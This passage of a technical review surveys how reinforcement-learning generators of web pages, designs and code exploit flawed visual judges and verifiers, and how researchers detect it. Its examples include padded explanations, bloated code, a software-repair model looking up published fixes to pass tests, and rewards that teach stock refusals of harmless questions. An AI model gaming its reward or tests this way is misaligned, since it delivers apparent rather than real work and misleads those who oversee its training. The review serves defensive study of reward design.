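Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 pages with this reward. On the simplest test pages, its position score rose from 13.1 to 33.6 out of 100, its alignment score from 40.1 to 60.3 and its style score from 37.1 to 52.2. On the most complex pages, the position score rose only from 1.8 to 2.4. Part of the improvement on simple pages probably comes from reproducing more of the content. Before training, fewer than a quarter of the elements generated by a smaller 3-billion-parameter model had a match in the target, and that share roughly doubled after training.

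These results use the reward's own scores. On an outside test, in which another model answers questions about the generated pages, the 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Lai and colleagues suggest that the pages in that test are too simple to show the difference. The position score is also fairly insensitive to small faults, since a sideways error of 8 pixels lowers it by less than 1%. The biggest limitation is that the reward needs a target, so it can't be used for most prompts.

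### Correcting the rules before training

The AeSlides and CogEvol teams often discovered weaknesses in their rules only after a generator had exploited them. In *WebGrader*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for weaknesses beforehand. Their system tests whether websites work, not whether their layout is sound, but its method could also be useful for layout rules.

WebGrader reads the user's request and lists the interactions the site must support, such as adding an item to a list and finding it there after reloading the page. It writes a Playwright script for each interaction and runs it in a browser, and a language model decides from the recorded results whether the interaction worked. Because the list comes only from the request, an interaction still counts as failed if the generator leaves out the button for it. This closes one of the loopholes that the WebCatalyst team suspected in its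 game training.

To improve the grader, Chen and colleagues built 100 working websites and 778 versions with one deliberate fault each. They ran the grader on some of these sites, traced each wrong verdict to a stage of the process and proposed a correction. They kept a correction only if it improved results on a separate set of sites without making any correct verdict wrong. After three rounds, they froze the grader and then used it for training.

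The table shows how the finished grader did on sites that had played no part in its development:

| Grader | Faults found (of 160) | Working sites accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 20% | 90% |
| Vision-language model that operates the site | 60% | 80% |
| WebGrader before improvement | 65% | 80% |
| WebGrader after improvement | 85% | 95% |

With only 20 working sites, the difference between 80% and 95% is three sites. The increase in faults found, from 104 to 136, is more reliable.

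Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave 70% of the weight to these tests and 30% to a judge's score for appearance. The resulting model passed 52.0% of functional tests, compared with 44.1% for a model trained with the unimproved grader. It also passed more of a separate set of fixed browser tests, 39.9% compared with 33.5%, so the gain was not limited to one evaluation method. Appearance scores were almost the same, at 3.48 and 3.46 out of 5 respectively.

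Freezing the grader keeps the reward consistent during training, but any undiscovered loophole stays exploitable until the run ends. Chen and colleagues planted faults only in the websites' program logic, so the method has not been tested on overlapping elements or clipped text.

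## Making the visual judge harder to fool

Measurements cannot show whether a headline belongs on top of a photograph or whether a design suits a gym, so many training loops still need a visual judge. Researchers have tried to strengthen these judges by giving them special training, changing the questions they answer, providing more evidence and updating them regularly. Most tests of these methods use finished pages or images, and only a few take place during a training run.

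### Training a judge on planted faults

Sun and colleagues trained ProofJudge, the small fault finder that led their ScreenProof test, from Qwen3.5-9B. They used 17,285 examples from the program that plants faults in page code, with exact boxes marking the faults. About 42% of the examples are clean pages, and the rest have one to four faults each. Before this training, the model had an F1 score of 0.04 and flagged most clean pages.

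ProofJudge reports a fault only when it gives the page less than about a 1.1% chance of being clean. Without this threshold it would flag 58% of clean generated screens instead of 9%, although its F1 would fall only from 0.48 to 0.46. The table compares it with Gemini 4 Argon, the best commercial judge in the test:

| Measure | ProofJudge | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| General faults found | 59% | 38% |
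| Local style faults found | 25% | 41% |
| Text layout faults found | 43% | 47% |
| Labels with touching letters found | 5% | 17% |
| Clean real screens flagged | 2% | 18% |
| Clean generated screens flagged | 9% | 18% |
| Cost per 1,000 pages | $0.04 | $4.42 |

The training reduced ProofJudge's false alarms far more than it improved its perception of fine detail. It still misses three-quarters of the faults where one element doesn't match the style of its page, and nearly all cases of touching letters.

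ProofJudge also had an advantage in this test, because the same program planted the faults in both its training pages and the test pages. On OwlEye's real Android screenshots, ProofJudge's F1 was 0.72 and Gemini 4 Argon's was 0.86. ProofJudge flagged about 71% of the faulty screens and 25% of the normal ones, so its Youden's index is 0.46, against 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon would therefore discourage shortcuts better for the kinds of fault in OwlEye, at about a hundred times the price.

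### When a fault report makes repairs worse

Some training loops, such as ReLook, pass the judge's comments to the generator for a rewrite. Sun and colleagues tested whether fault reports help with this kind of repair. They took 85 pages with one style fault each, such as a square corner among round ones, and 40 clean pages. A separate model, gpt-6.1-sol, received each page's HTML and screenshot, and in most conditions a report of what was wrong:

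| Report given to the repair model | Faults repaired | Clean pages changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 12% |
| The true fault | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |

The repair model did well on its own and worse when given either judge's findings. The findings came with an instruction to fix only the reported problems that were real and to change nothing else. If a report named the wrong element, the instruction ruled out fixing the actual fault, and if a report was empty, the model had nothing to fix. A looser instruction might have made the drop in performance smaller.

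The judges did somewhat better when they only decided which pages needed repair. The repair model then fixed 72% of the faults when Gemini 4 Argon chose the pages and 28% when ProofJudge did. Repairing every page costs about $80 per 1,000 pages. Repairing only the pages ProofJudge selects lowers this to about $17 but misses many faults.

Sun and colleagues propose ProofJudge as a cheap first check before a designer reviews a page. They did not train a generator on its findings, so its value as a reward is unknown. During training, a generator could produce faults that the program never planted, and ProofJudge might miss those more often than the planted ones.

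### Hiding the right answer among the candidates

Judges in the FOCUS experiments were more sensitive to errors when they compared images than when they scored them one at a time. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a check into such comparisons. In its benchmark, six models each rebuild 29 real phone apps in React from screenshots. A judge then ranks the six versions of a screen by how closely they match the original design.

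The candidates also include the original screenshot, without a label. It matches the reference pixel for pixel, so a competent judge must rank it first. If the judge ranks it anywhere else, the software discards the ranking and runs the judge again.

The same check helped the team choose a judge. In 33 trial rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed the original first almost every time. GPT-5.1 failed too often to qualify, because it reasoned that the original was not an independent candidate and ranked it last. It had evidently identified the right image but misunderstood the task, which would ruin a reward just as a failure of perception would.

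A judge that ordered the seven images at random would pass one time in seven, so a single pass proves little, but a long run of passes rules out guessing. The check is still easy, because a judge can pick out an exact copy from six imperfect ones without being able to detect an 8-pixel misalignment. It can also pass while putting the other six in the wrong order.

Wu and colleagues preferred ranking to pairwise comparison partly because they measured a position bias of 23.3% in pairwise comparisons. Ranking also takes fewer judge calls. One call can rank a GRPO group of eight pages, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

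Most web page prompts have no original page to hide. A training team could instead copy one of the generated pages, plant a fault in the copy, add it to the pages being ranked, and discard any ranking that puts the copy above its source. This would test whether the judge can detect the particular fault that matters, but a judge that could not detect it would still pass half the time by chance. The WebCatalyst team's Visual Anchor also compares each game with a reference, but it has no built-in check that the judge made the comparison properly.

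### Giving the judge code, video or both

Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *WebVR*, measured how much different kinds of evidence help a judge. Their benchmark asks models to recreate 175 web pages from screen recordings. For a sample of 50 comparisons, five interface design experts chose the generated page that came closer to the recording. Three judges then evaluated the same pages from the code, from a video of the page scrolling and responding to the pointer, or from both. They did this with and without a checklist of yes-or-no items. The table shows their average agreement with the experts:

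| Evidence | No checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

The checklist affected the judges' agreement with the experts more than the type of evidence did. Adding the code to the video slightly lowered agreement when the judges had no checklist, perhaps because they had no guidance on how to weigh the two. The combination did best once they had the checklist, and one judge, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with the experts 96% of the time. There were only 50 comparisons, so a two-point difference amounts to one comparison.

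Judges that received only code sometimes gave high scores to pages that rendered blank. Those that received only video could not reliably tell the stronger models' pages apart.

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on ordinary requests without a target design. They collected 6,858 pairs of websites from Code Arena, where users try two anonymous models' sites and vote for one. They kept only pairs with a clear winner and a user who spent one to ten minutes on the sites. An AI agent then operated each site for up to 30 steps, and a judge predicted the user's vote.

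Gemini 3 Flash correctly predicted 65.6% of users' votes from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot of the landing page added, and 69.1% with a recording of the agent's session added as well. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve significantly with either addition. The votes also reflect everything a user cared about, so the gain is weak evidence about layout in particular.

### What happened when these judges supplied the reward

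Chi and colleagues also used this kind of evidence in training. They used earlier votes to train two reward models, one on code and the other only on recordings of interaction, and trained a generator against each. To save money, they replaced the agent with a script that clicked at random. The generator trained against the recording-based model wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other generator. A separate automated judge gave it a win rate 6.7 percentage points higher than the untrained model's.

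The comparison includes no reward model trained on still screenshots, so it cannot show whether the benefit came from interacting with the pages or just from judging their appearance instead of their code.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen team, compares an interactive judge with static ones during training. A generator trained with the static judges, which work from fixed screenshots and source code, wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript to raise its score. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team attributes this to the interactive reward depending on how the page behaves, not on its source. But the interactive judge also receives the source code, so this explanation is incomplete.

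The interactive judge can still miss layout faults. A planning model chooses every click before the session begins. This takes less compute than deciding step by step, but the model cannot react to a menu that opens in an unexpected place. The judge then receives only sampled frames from the recording. Like the interaction probes in CogEvol, the judge can penalize an overlap only if some action exposes it.

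### Asking several simple questions

When a judge is asked only one general question, a generator can score well in many ways. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image generation. Its method searches for an image that a vision-language model scores highly, without training the generator. To get a clock showing 4:45, the researchers asked the model, "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face and the hands in the wrong place.

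They first tried a longer question that ruled out such tricks. This worked when there were only a few to rule out, but it became unreliable with four or more conditions. Splitting the question worked better. They asked separately whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9 and whether the second hand pointed at 12. The reward is then

$$r = \sum_k \sigma\left(\ell_k^{\text{yes}} - \ell_k^{\text{no}}\right)$$

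where $\ell_k^{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_k^{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for answering yes and no to question $k$, and $\sigma$ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Written digits no longer help much, because they don't move the hands.

A web page judge could similarly answer whether every product description ends with a complete sentence, whether any text crosses the edge of its card, and whether any button covers a heading. Clipped text would then fail the first question even if the row looked tidy. However, Sabour and colleagues support their finding with examples rather than measured rates. Each extra question also requires another call to the judge.

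A sum also lets a page offset one bad answer with several good ones. *The Verification Horizon* describes a checklist with an average of 25.9 items per web page, of which 12.9%, or about three, concern layout. If all items counted equally, a page that failed every layout item could still get 87% of the score.

A checklist also covers only what its writer anticipated. Dai and colleagues generate 32 to 248 items for each page from a description of the intended design, so the items mostly test whether planned elements are present and correct. A page with a cookie banner covering the checkout button may not fail any of them. The checklist did spread out the judges' scores, which were otherwise high and close together, making them a poor basis for GRPO's comparisons.

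### One scorer for each design principle

Gandhi, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Through the APRISM*, split the judge itself instead of the question. Their dataset, PRISM, starts with about 22,000 professional posters and other graphic designs. For each one, software makes five damaged copies, which violate coherence, readability, contrast, alignment and overlap respectively. A separate small scorer then learns each principle:

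$$g_p(x) = \sigma\left(\phi(x)^{\top} W_p\right)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers that an image model computes from design $x$, and $W_p$ holds the learned weights for principle $p$. All five scorers share this image model, so none of them can use a detail that it loses.

The scorers are only moderately accurate. Their F1 scores range from 0.72 for overlap to 0.76 for alignment, on test sets where flagging every design would give 0.67. Each scorer responds mainly to its own principle, while GPT-4o tended to lower its ratings on several principles at once. A team could therefore use the scorers to identify which quality changed during training, even if a single score remained unreliable.

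Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pick the elements at fault from a list. Its F1 for overlap was 0.77, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o. The list contains only pairs of elements that intersect, so the model has to decide which intersections are mistakes but doesn't have to search the image for them.

A model trained to recognize layout faults could complement geometric measurements well. A script could list the overlapping elements on a web page, and the model could then decide which overlaps are faults. Gandhi and colleagues tested such a model only on graphic designs with artificial faults, and they leave its use as a training reward to future work.

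### Adding a second judge

Several judges together can catch more faults than one if they miss different faults. Sun and colleagues tested this by combining the findings of ProofJudge and Gemini 4 Argon. Each judge alone found about 40% of the faults in the main test. If their misses were independent, together they would have found about 64%. They found 55%, so they share more misses than chance would predict. The pair also flagged 24% of clean generated screens, more than either judge alone, and its F1 of 0.44 was lower than ProofJudge's.

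Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. When gpt-6.1-sol checked only the pages that ProofJudge had flagged, its false alarm rate on clean generated screens fell from 36% to 4%, and its recall fell from 37% to 28%. This could be a good trade for training, because false alarms on sound pages weaken the penalty for a shortcut as much as misses do. Gemini 4 Argon benefited less from the same arrangement, and its F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.33.

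Neither arrangement helps with a fault that every judge misses. For example, ProofJudge found none of the icon faults that look normal on their page, and the five commercial judges found almost none. A second judge from the same developer may add especially little. In *The Verification Horizon*, two Qwen models ranked eight generators almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93. A second judge that nearly always agrees with the first offers little protection when the first is wrong.

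These tests all use fixed pages. They do not show whether training against two judges produces fewer layout exploits than training against one.

### Updating the judge as the generator changes

A judge that works well at the start of training may work badly later, because the generator's pages change. *CoRe* (2026) describes an extreme case from video generation. Within a few hundred updates, the generator was producing videos unlike any its reward model had learned from, and the reward model gave them all high scores regardless of quality. The remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the generator's newest videos. A general-purpose judge might not fail as quickly, because it has learned from a much wider range of images.

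The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a generator improves. Its strongest evidence comes from software repair, where a model can pass the tests by looking up the published fix. A monitor checks the model's actions for such tricks and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines recent attempts for new tricks and adds any it finds to the monitor's list. On average over three benchmarks, the share of tasks passed with a listed trick fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

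The monitor used in training also produced these figures, so any trick it missed would count as a genuine success. The comparison was between training with the monitor and training without one, so it does not isolate the benefit of updating the list.

Updating the judge also carries risks. For example, retraining it on its own verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention in their survey JarvisEvo, a co-adaptive system that uses verifiable data to prevent this. For web pages, a program could create such data by planting faults in copies of the generator's latest pages and labeling them from the code changes rather than from a model's judgments. Retraining the judge on these copies would keep it up to date with the generator's style, but would teach it only the faults that the program can plant.

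Updating the judge mid-run also makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. GRPO can still work if the same version of the judge scores every page in a group. But the average reward would no longer be a good measure of progress over time, so the team would need a fixed judge or measurement to track it.

### Do exploits disappear or move?

A stronger judge can discourage one shortcut but not another. In the earlier example of clipped product cards, a new judge that raised Youden's index from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the expected penalty from 0.4 points to 1, and training would start to discourage clipping. To fit the text inside the card, the generator could shorten it or make the card taller, but it could also squeeze the letters together. If the judge rarely detects touching letters, penalizing clipping would make squeezing more useful.

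This example is invented, but there is related evidence from image generation. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), rewards for attractive pictures tend to produce oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while rewards for matching the prompt tend to produce deformed objects and distorted text. In the web page experiments, interaction removed the incentive to write ever longer code, but we can't tell from code length and build success whether overlaps or clipped text became more common.

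A better judge can improve results without just moving the problem elsewhere. WebCatalyst's games ended with better aesthetics and functionality when a more accurate judge supplied the reward. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) provides a more direct check. Its judge answers between 4 and 12 questions about each animation, and people checked the judge's verdicts at each stage of training for a 7-billion-parameter model. They agreed with 100% of the verdicts before training, 88.2% after training on examples and 88.7% after reinforcement learning.

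The judge therefore did not become less accurate overall during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against a large exploit. But the kind of error it made could still have changed. If the judge had wrongly rejected some animations before reinforcement learning and wrongly accepted a similar number afterwards, agreement would have stayed about the same while the generator learned to exploit the judge.

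## Checking a trained generator for exploits

A rising training score can come from better pages, from the judge's mistakes or from both. To find out which, a team can test the judge before training, then compare its scores with other evidence during and after training.

### Planting faults before training

The simplest test is to take a sound page, plant one fault in its code and have the judge score both versions. ScreenProof's program does this for phone screens. For web pages, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026), in *WebCompass*, provide a ready list of faults. They studied more than 200 community submissions to v0 and related bug reports, and sorted the most frequent problems into eleven types:

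| Type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | One element covers another |
| Crowding | The space between elements is missing |
| Text overlap | Text leaves its container and runs over its neighbours |
| Alignment | An element is out of line with similar ones |
| Colour and contrast | Text is almost the same colour as its background |
| Overflow | Content is too big for a fixed-size container |
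| Sizing | An element has extreme or distorted dimensions |
| Semantic error | A generic tag replaces a meaningful one, such as a heading |
| Nesting error | One element is illegally inside another, such as a link in a link |
| Loss of interactivity | A control ignores clicks |
| Missing attributes | An image lacks its text description, for example |

Lei and colleagues use these faults to test whether models can repair pages, but the same pages could also test a judge. A language model inserts each fault, and the benchmark stores the exact text replacement that reverses it. The first seven types are normally visible in a screenshot, but a control that doesn't respond to clicks is not.

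The result of the test is the average drop in score over $n$ pages:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{clean}} - s_i^{\text{faulty}}\right)$$

In the notation of the earlier card example, this drop estimates $(q-f)\,c - g$, the expected penalty for a fault minus any polish the fault adds. A team can measure this difference without knowing $q$, $f$, $c$ or $g$. If $\bar{D}$ is clearly positive, training should discourage the fault. If it is near zero, the fault will probably persist, and if it is negative, the fault is likely to spread.

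Judges' scores are noisy, so a small drop may be due to chance. *Reward Auditor* (2025) recommends a paired statistical test on the differences between the two versions' scores. If 100 pages lose 0.3 points on average and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15. The drop is then two standard errors, which is only just distinguishable from chance. The test also needs harmless edits, like those Khan and colleagues made to images, because otherwise a judge that lowers its score after any change would appear to detect harmful ones.

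### The bait test

Planted faults cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. A bait test instead trains a model on a deliberately superficial reward and checks whether the judge prefers the result. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simulated humanoid robot. Their judge, GPT-4o, rated short videos of the robot's movement from 0 to 10. The bait reward favoured an upright torso and symmetrical arm swings but did not discourage jerky leg movements.

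The judge's average scores were 4.81, 5.02 and 5.01 at three strengths of the bait reward, and 4.92 for the robot trained with the full method. These differences are within the variation between runs, so the bait reward gave no clear advantage, and Fu and colleagues consider the worry about their judge refuted.

However, the judge scored the bait robots about the same as the others, even though their joint acceleration, which measures jerkiness, was five to six times as high. Training on a reward based on those scores would therefore do little to remove the jerks. The bait robots had also trained for only half as many steps, so they might have outscored the others with more training.

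For web pages, a bait reward could count gradients, shadows and rounded cards and ignore overlapping elements. If the judge preferred pages from a model trained on this reward to pages from the starting model, the judge would be unsafe to use as a reward. A tie would also be a warning if the trained model's pages had more overlaps.

### Auditing how the judge ranks known examples

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit can predict what training will do. A verifier is any program or model that supplies the reward. In the task, a set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the target domain, and the model must name the features that caused the decision. The true score can be computed exactly, because a program can check all 124,416 combinations of feature values to find which features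 caused the decision.

The team then built flawed verifiers and had each one score explanations of known quality, some padded with irrelevant features. The audit records each verifier's selection error, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half. It also records whether the verifier is optimistic, meaning that it scores explanations above their true value on average.

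A 4-billion-parameter model with a true score of 0.731 then trained against each verifier for 150 steps. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs:

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores padding | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
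| Accepts any set of features that includes enough relevant ones | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The two verifiers that overlooked padding gave scores that were too high, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run the verifier's score was 0.940 while the true score was 0.667. The verifier that misread at random did about as much damage, but its scores fell too, so a team would have noticed. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

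Together, selection error, the direction of the bias and the frequency of tied scores in a short pilot predicted which kind of outcome a run would have. Arunkumar and colleagues expected the model to exploit a language model judge because the judge was generous at the start. But the audit showed that the judge ranked explanations well, and training with it reached 0.865, level with the exact verifier's average.

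They fitted the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact training, as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the scores in a group differ. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They made this fit after the first set of runs, and its constants did not hold up later. In ten further runs with a verifier that overlooked padding, the model always ended below its control, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. The audit can therefore warn of a type of failure but can't forecast its size. For a web page judge, the equivalent test set would contain several versions of each page in a known order of quality, such as a sound page, one with a clipped card and one with every card clipped.

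### Comparing the reward with other evidence

During training, the team can plot the reward alongside a held-out judge's score, measured geometry and human ratings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of text models, scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores, because a judge that always scores half a point too high only shifts its curve upwards. If both judges miss the same fault, the gap stays constant as the fault spreads, and only the geometry measurements or human ratings can reveal it.

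The result of a check can depend on the evidence used. In AeSlides, GPT-5-mini ranked the run trained on its own scores above one that people rated higher. CogEvol found the full damage to its games only after rescoring them with an interaction probe. *Visual-ERM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that write chart code: visual and text-based rewards rose quickly, but the trained models did not consistently beat the starting model.

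When the reward is a checklist, a team can track the items that the generator has just learned to pass and test whether judges not used in training also pass them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this every 25 steps with answers to medical questions. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the share of newly passed items that all three held-out judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while its training reward kept rising.

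Using the stronger judge did not fix every problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, judges without the checklist still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. People who check web pages should therefore judge each page as a whole as well as against the training checklist.

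### Counting newly rewarded failures

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, define measures that compare outputs from before and after training. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the oracle, the evaluator that stands in for the truth. The three main measures are:

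$$\text{hacking rate} = P(\text{hacked}), \qquad \text{newly rewarded failure rate} = P(\text{hacked} \mid r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}})$$

$$\text{reward–oracle gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(o_i^{\text{after}} - o_i^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here "hacked" is the oracle's label for an output, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question, that gets a high reward but fails the task. The training reward is $r$, and $o$ is the oracle's score from 0 to 10. The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the oracle's score and, despite its name, doesn't include the reward. A negative value means that outputs got worse.

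One reward depended only on whether the model answered or refused, and it favoured refusals. With this reward, the 2-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 42.6% on clear questions and 48.1% when the test included ambiguous ones. Its reward–oracle gap was −0.98 on the clear questions. In several settings the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate, so failures were concentrated among outputs whose reward had risen.

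Eight invented web pages show how the measures work. The judge's score is the training reward, a person rates the quality, and a serious layout fault counts as hacked. Each cell gives the value before and after training:

| Page | Judge's score | Human rating | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 6 → 8 | 6 → 4 | no → yes |
| Recipes | 5 → 7 | 5 → 7 | no → no |
| Shop | 6 → 9 | 7 → 4 | no → yes |
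| Portfolio | 7 → 7 | 6 → 6 | no → no |
| Blog | 7 → 6 | 6 → 6 | no → no |
| Bank | 5 → 6 | 4 → 5 | yes → yes |
| Museum | 6 → 8 | 5 → 7 | no → no |
| Travel | 8 → 7 | 7 → 7 | no → no |

The judge's average score rose by one point while the average human rating didn't change, so the reward–oracle gap is 0. After training, three of the eight pages have a serious fault, which is a hacking rate of 37.5%. The judge's score rose on five pages, and three of those are faulty, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%.

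A newly rewarded failure rate above the hacking rate does not prove that training creates failures, although Yao and colleagues interpret it that way. The bank page counts as a newly rewarded failure even though its fault existed before training and the page improved in other ways. Counting only faults that were absent before training gives two pages out of five, or 40%. Some of those faults could still have appeared by chance, so the team should generate several pages per prompt from both models.

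### Judges that share mistakes

A held-out judge from the same model family as the training judge may miss the same exploits, because the two can share training data and an image encoder. The study by Yao and colleagues has this weakness, since its oracle and trained models are all versions of Qwen3-VL. For text, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

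Choosing another company's model may not be enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when comparing text answers. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\rho}$$

independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Leading models from different companies had errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate.

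Visual judges can share a bias too. Fu and colleagues had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate about 100 robot videos, and all four gave higher scores to jerkier movement, with an average correlation of 0.66. The videos came from only two trained robots, so other differences between the robots may partly explain the higher scores.

### Averages that hide a collapse

The overall average can rise even when one page type gets much worse. Games make up 12% of CogEvol's test set. If their score fell by 40 points and all other pages gained 6, the average would still rise by about half a point. Within a page type, the average can also rise while some pages get worse. With a better reward, the largest model in the study by Yao and colleagues had a positive reward–oracle gap of 0.22, but 26.4% of its answers were worse than before.

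A combined score can also hide a specific fault. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest F1 score, 0.779. It named nearly every feature, so it missed few relevant ones, which outweighed its low precision. A team should therefore report results separately for each page type and each fault, along with the share of pages that got worse.

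### An experiment on resolution and viewport

No published experiment has varied only a visual judge's input and counted the resulting layout faults. Such an experiment could train the same generator four times, with the same prompts, judge and settings. The judge would receive sharp screenshots in two runs and blurred ones in the other two. In each pair, one run would use only desktop screenshots and the other would add phone screenshots.

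Software would blur each screen-sized tile by shrinking it to 0.43 of its width and height, the scale to which a recent Claude model reduces the 6,000-pixel page, and then enlarging it to its original size. The judge would receive the same number of images and visual tokens, but with less detail. The desktop-only runs should use a second desktop width in place of the phone view, so that extra images alone can't explain a difference.

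If the judge's evidence determines which faults disappear, the results should look like this:

| Fault | Runs in which it should become rarer |
|---|---|
| Button covers a heading on desktop | All four |
| Small spacing fault on desktop | The two with sharp images |
| Cards run off a phone screen | The two with phone screenshots |
| Open menu runs off the screen | None, because no screenshot includes an open menu |

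The check should start with planted faults, to find a spacing fault that the judge penalizes in sharp images but not in blurred ones. Comparing resolutions can't work without such a fault.

At every checkpoint, the generator would write pages for 200 held-out prompts, spread evenly over several page types. A script would count the faults at desktop and phone widths, with menus open and closed, and these counts would never enter the reward. The renderer in *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* already returns much of the necessary data, including font sizes and a rectangle for each line of text. The script should also record the number of elements and the amount of text, since a page with less content has fewer places where faults can occur. If about 20% of pages have a given fault, 200 pages are enough to detect a change of roughly 8 percentage points. People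 should also rate a sample of the pages without knowing which checkpoint each page came from.

Two further runs would serve as controls. One would shuffle the scores within each group to show how much the pages drift when the reward carries no information. The other would contain a known exploit, which could be a bonus for clipped text. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this with text answers, adding a bonus for features such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps, and features that already tended to accompany good answers spread sooner. If the script found no increase in clipping, either the run was too short or the script was missing the fault.

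Each version needs at least three runs. Fu and colleagues reduced their robot's joint acceleration by 59.5% in a single long run, but by only 7.2% on average in three new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. At the price used earlier, image input for twelve runs the size of ReLook's would cost about $13,000 for one set of desktop tiles. The second view and the controls would add to that cost.

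After training, the team would apply the repair-and-rescore test described earlier to the finished pages. The signs of a layout exploit would be a higher reward, a fault that is more common than in both the starting model and the shuffled run, and a lower score when that fault is repaired. If phone layouts improve just as much when the judge sees no phone screenshots, the generator has learned something that generalizes beyond what the judge could see.
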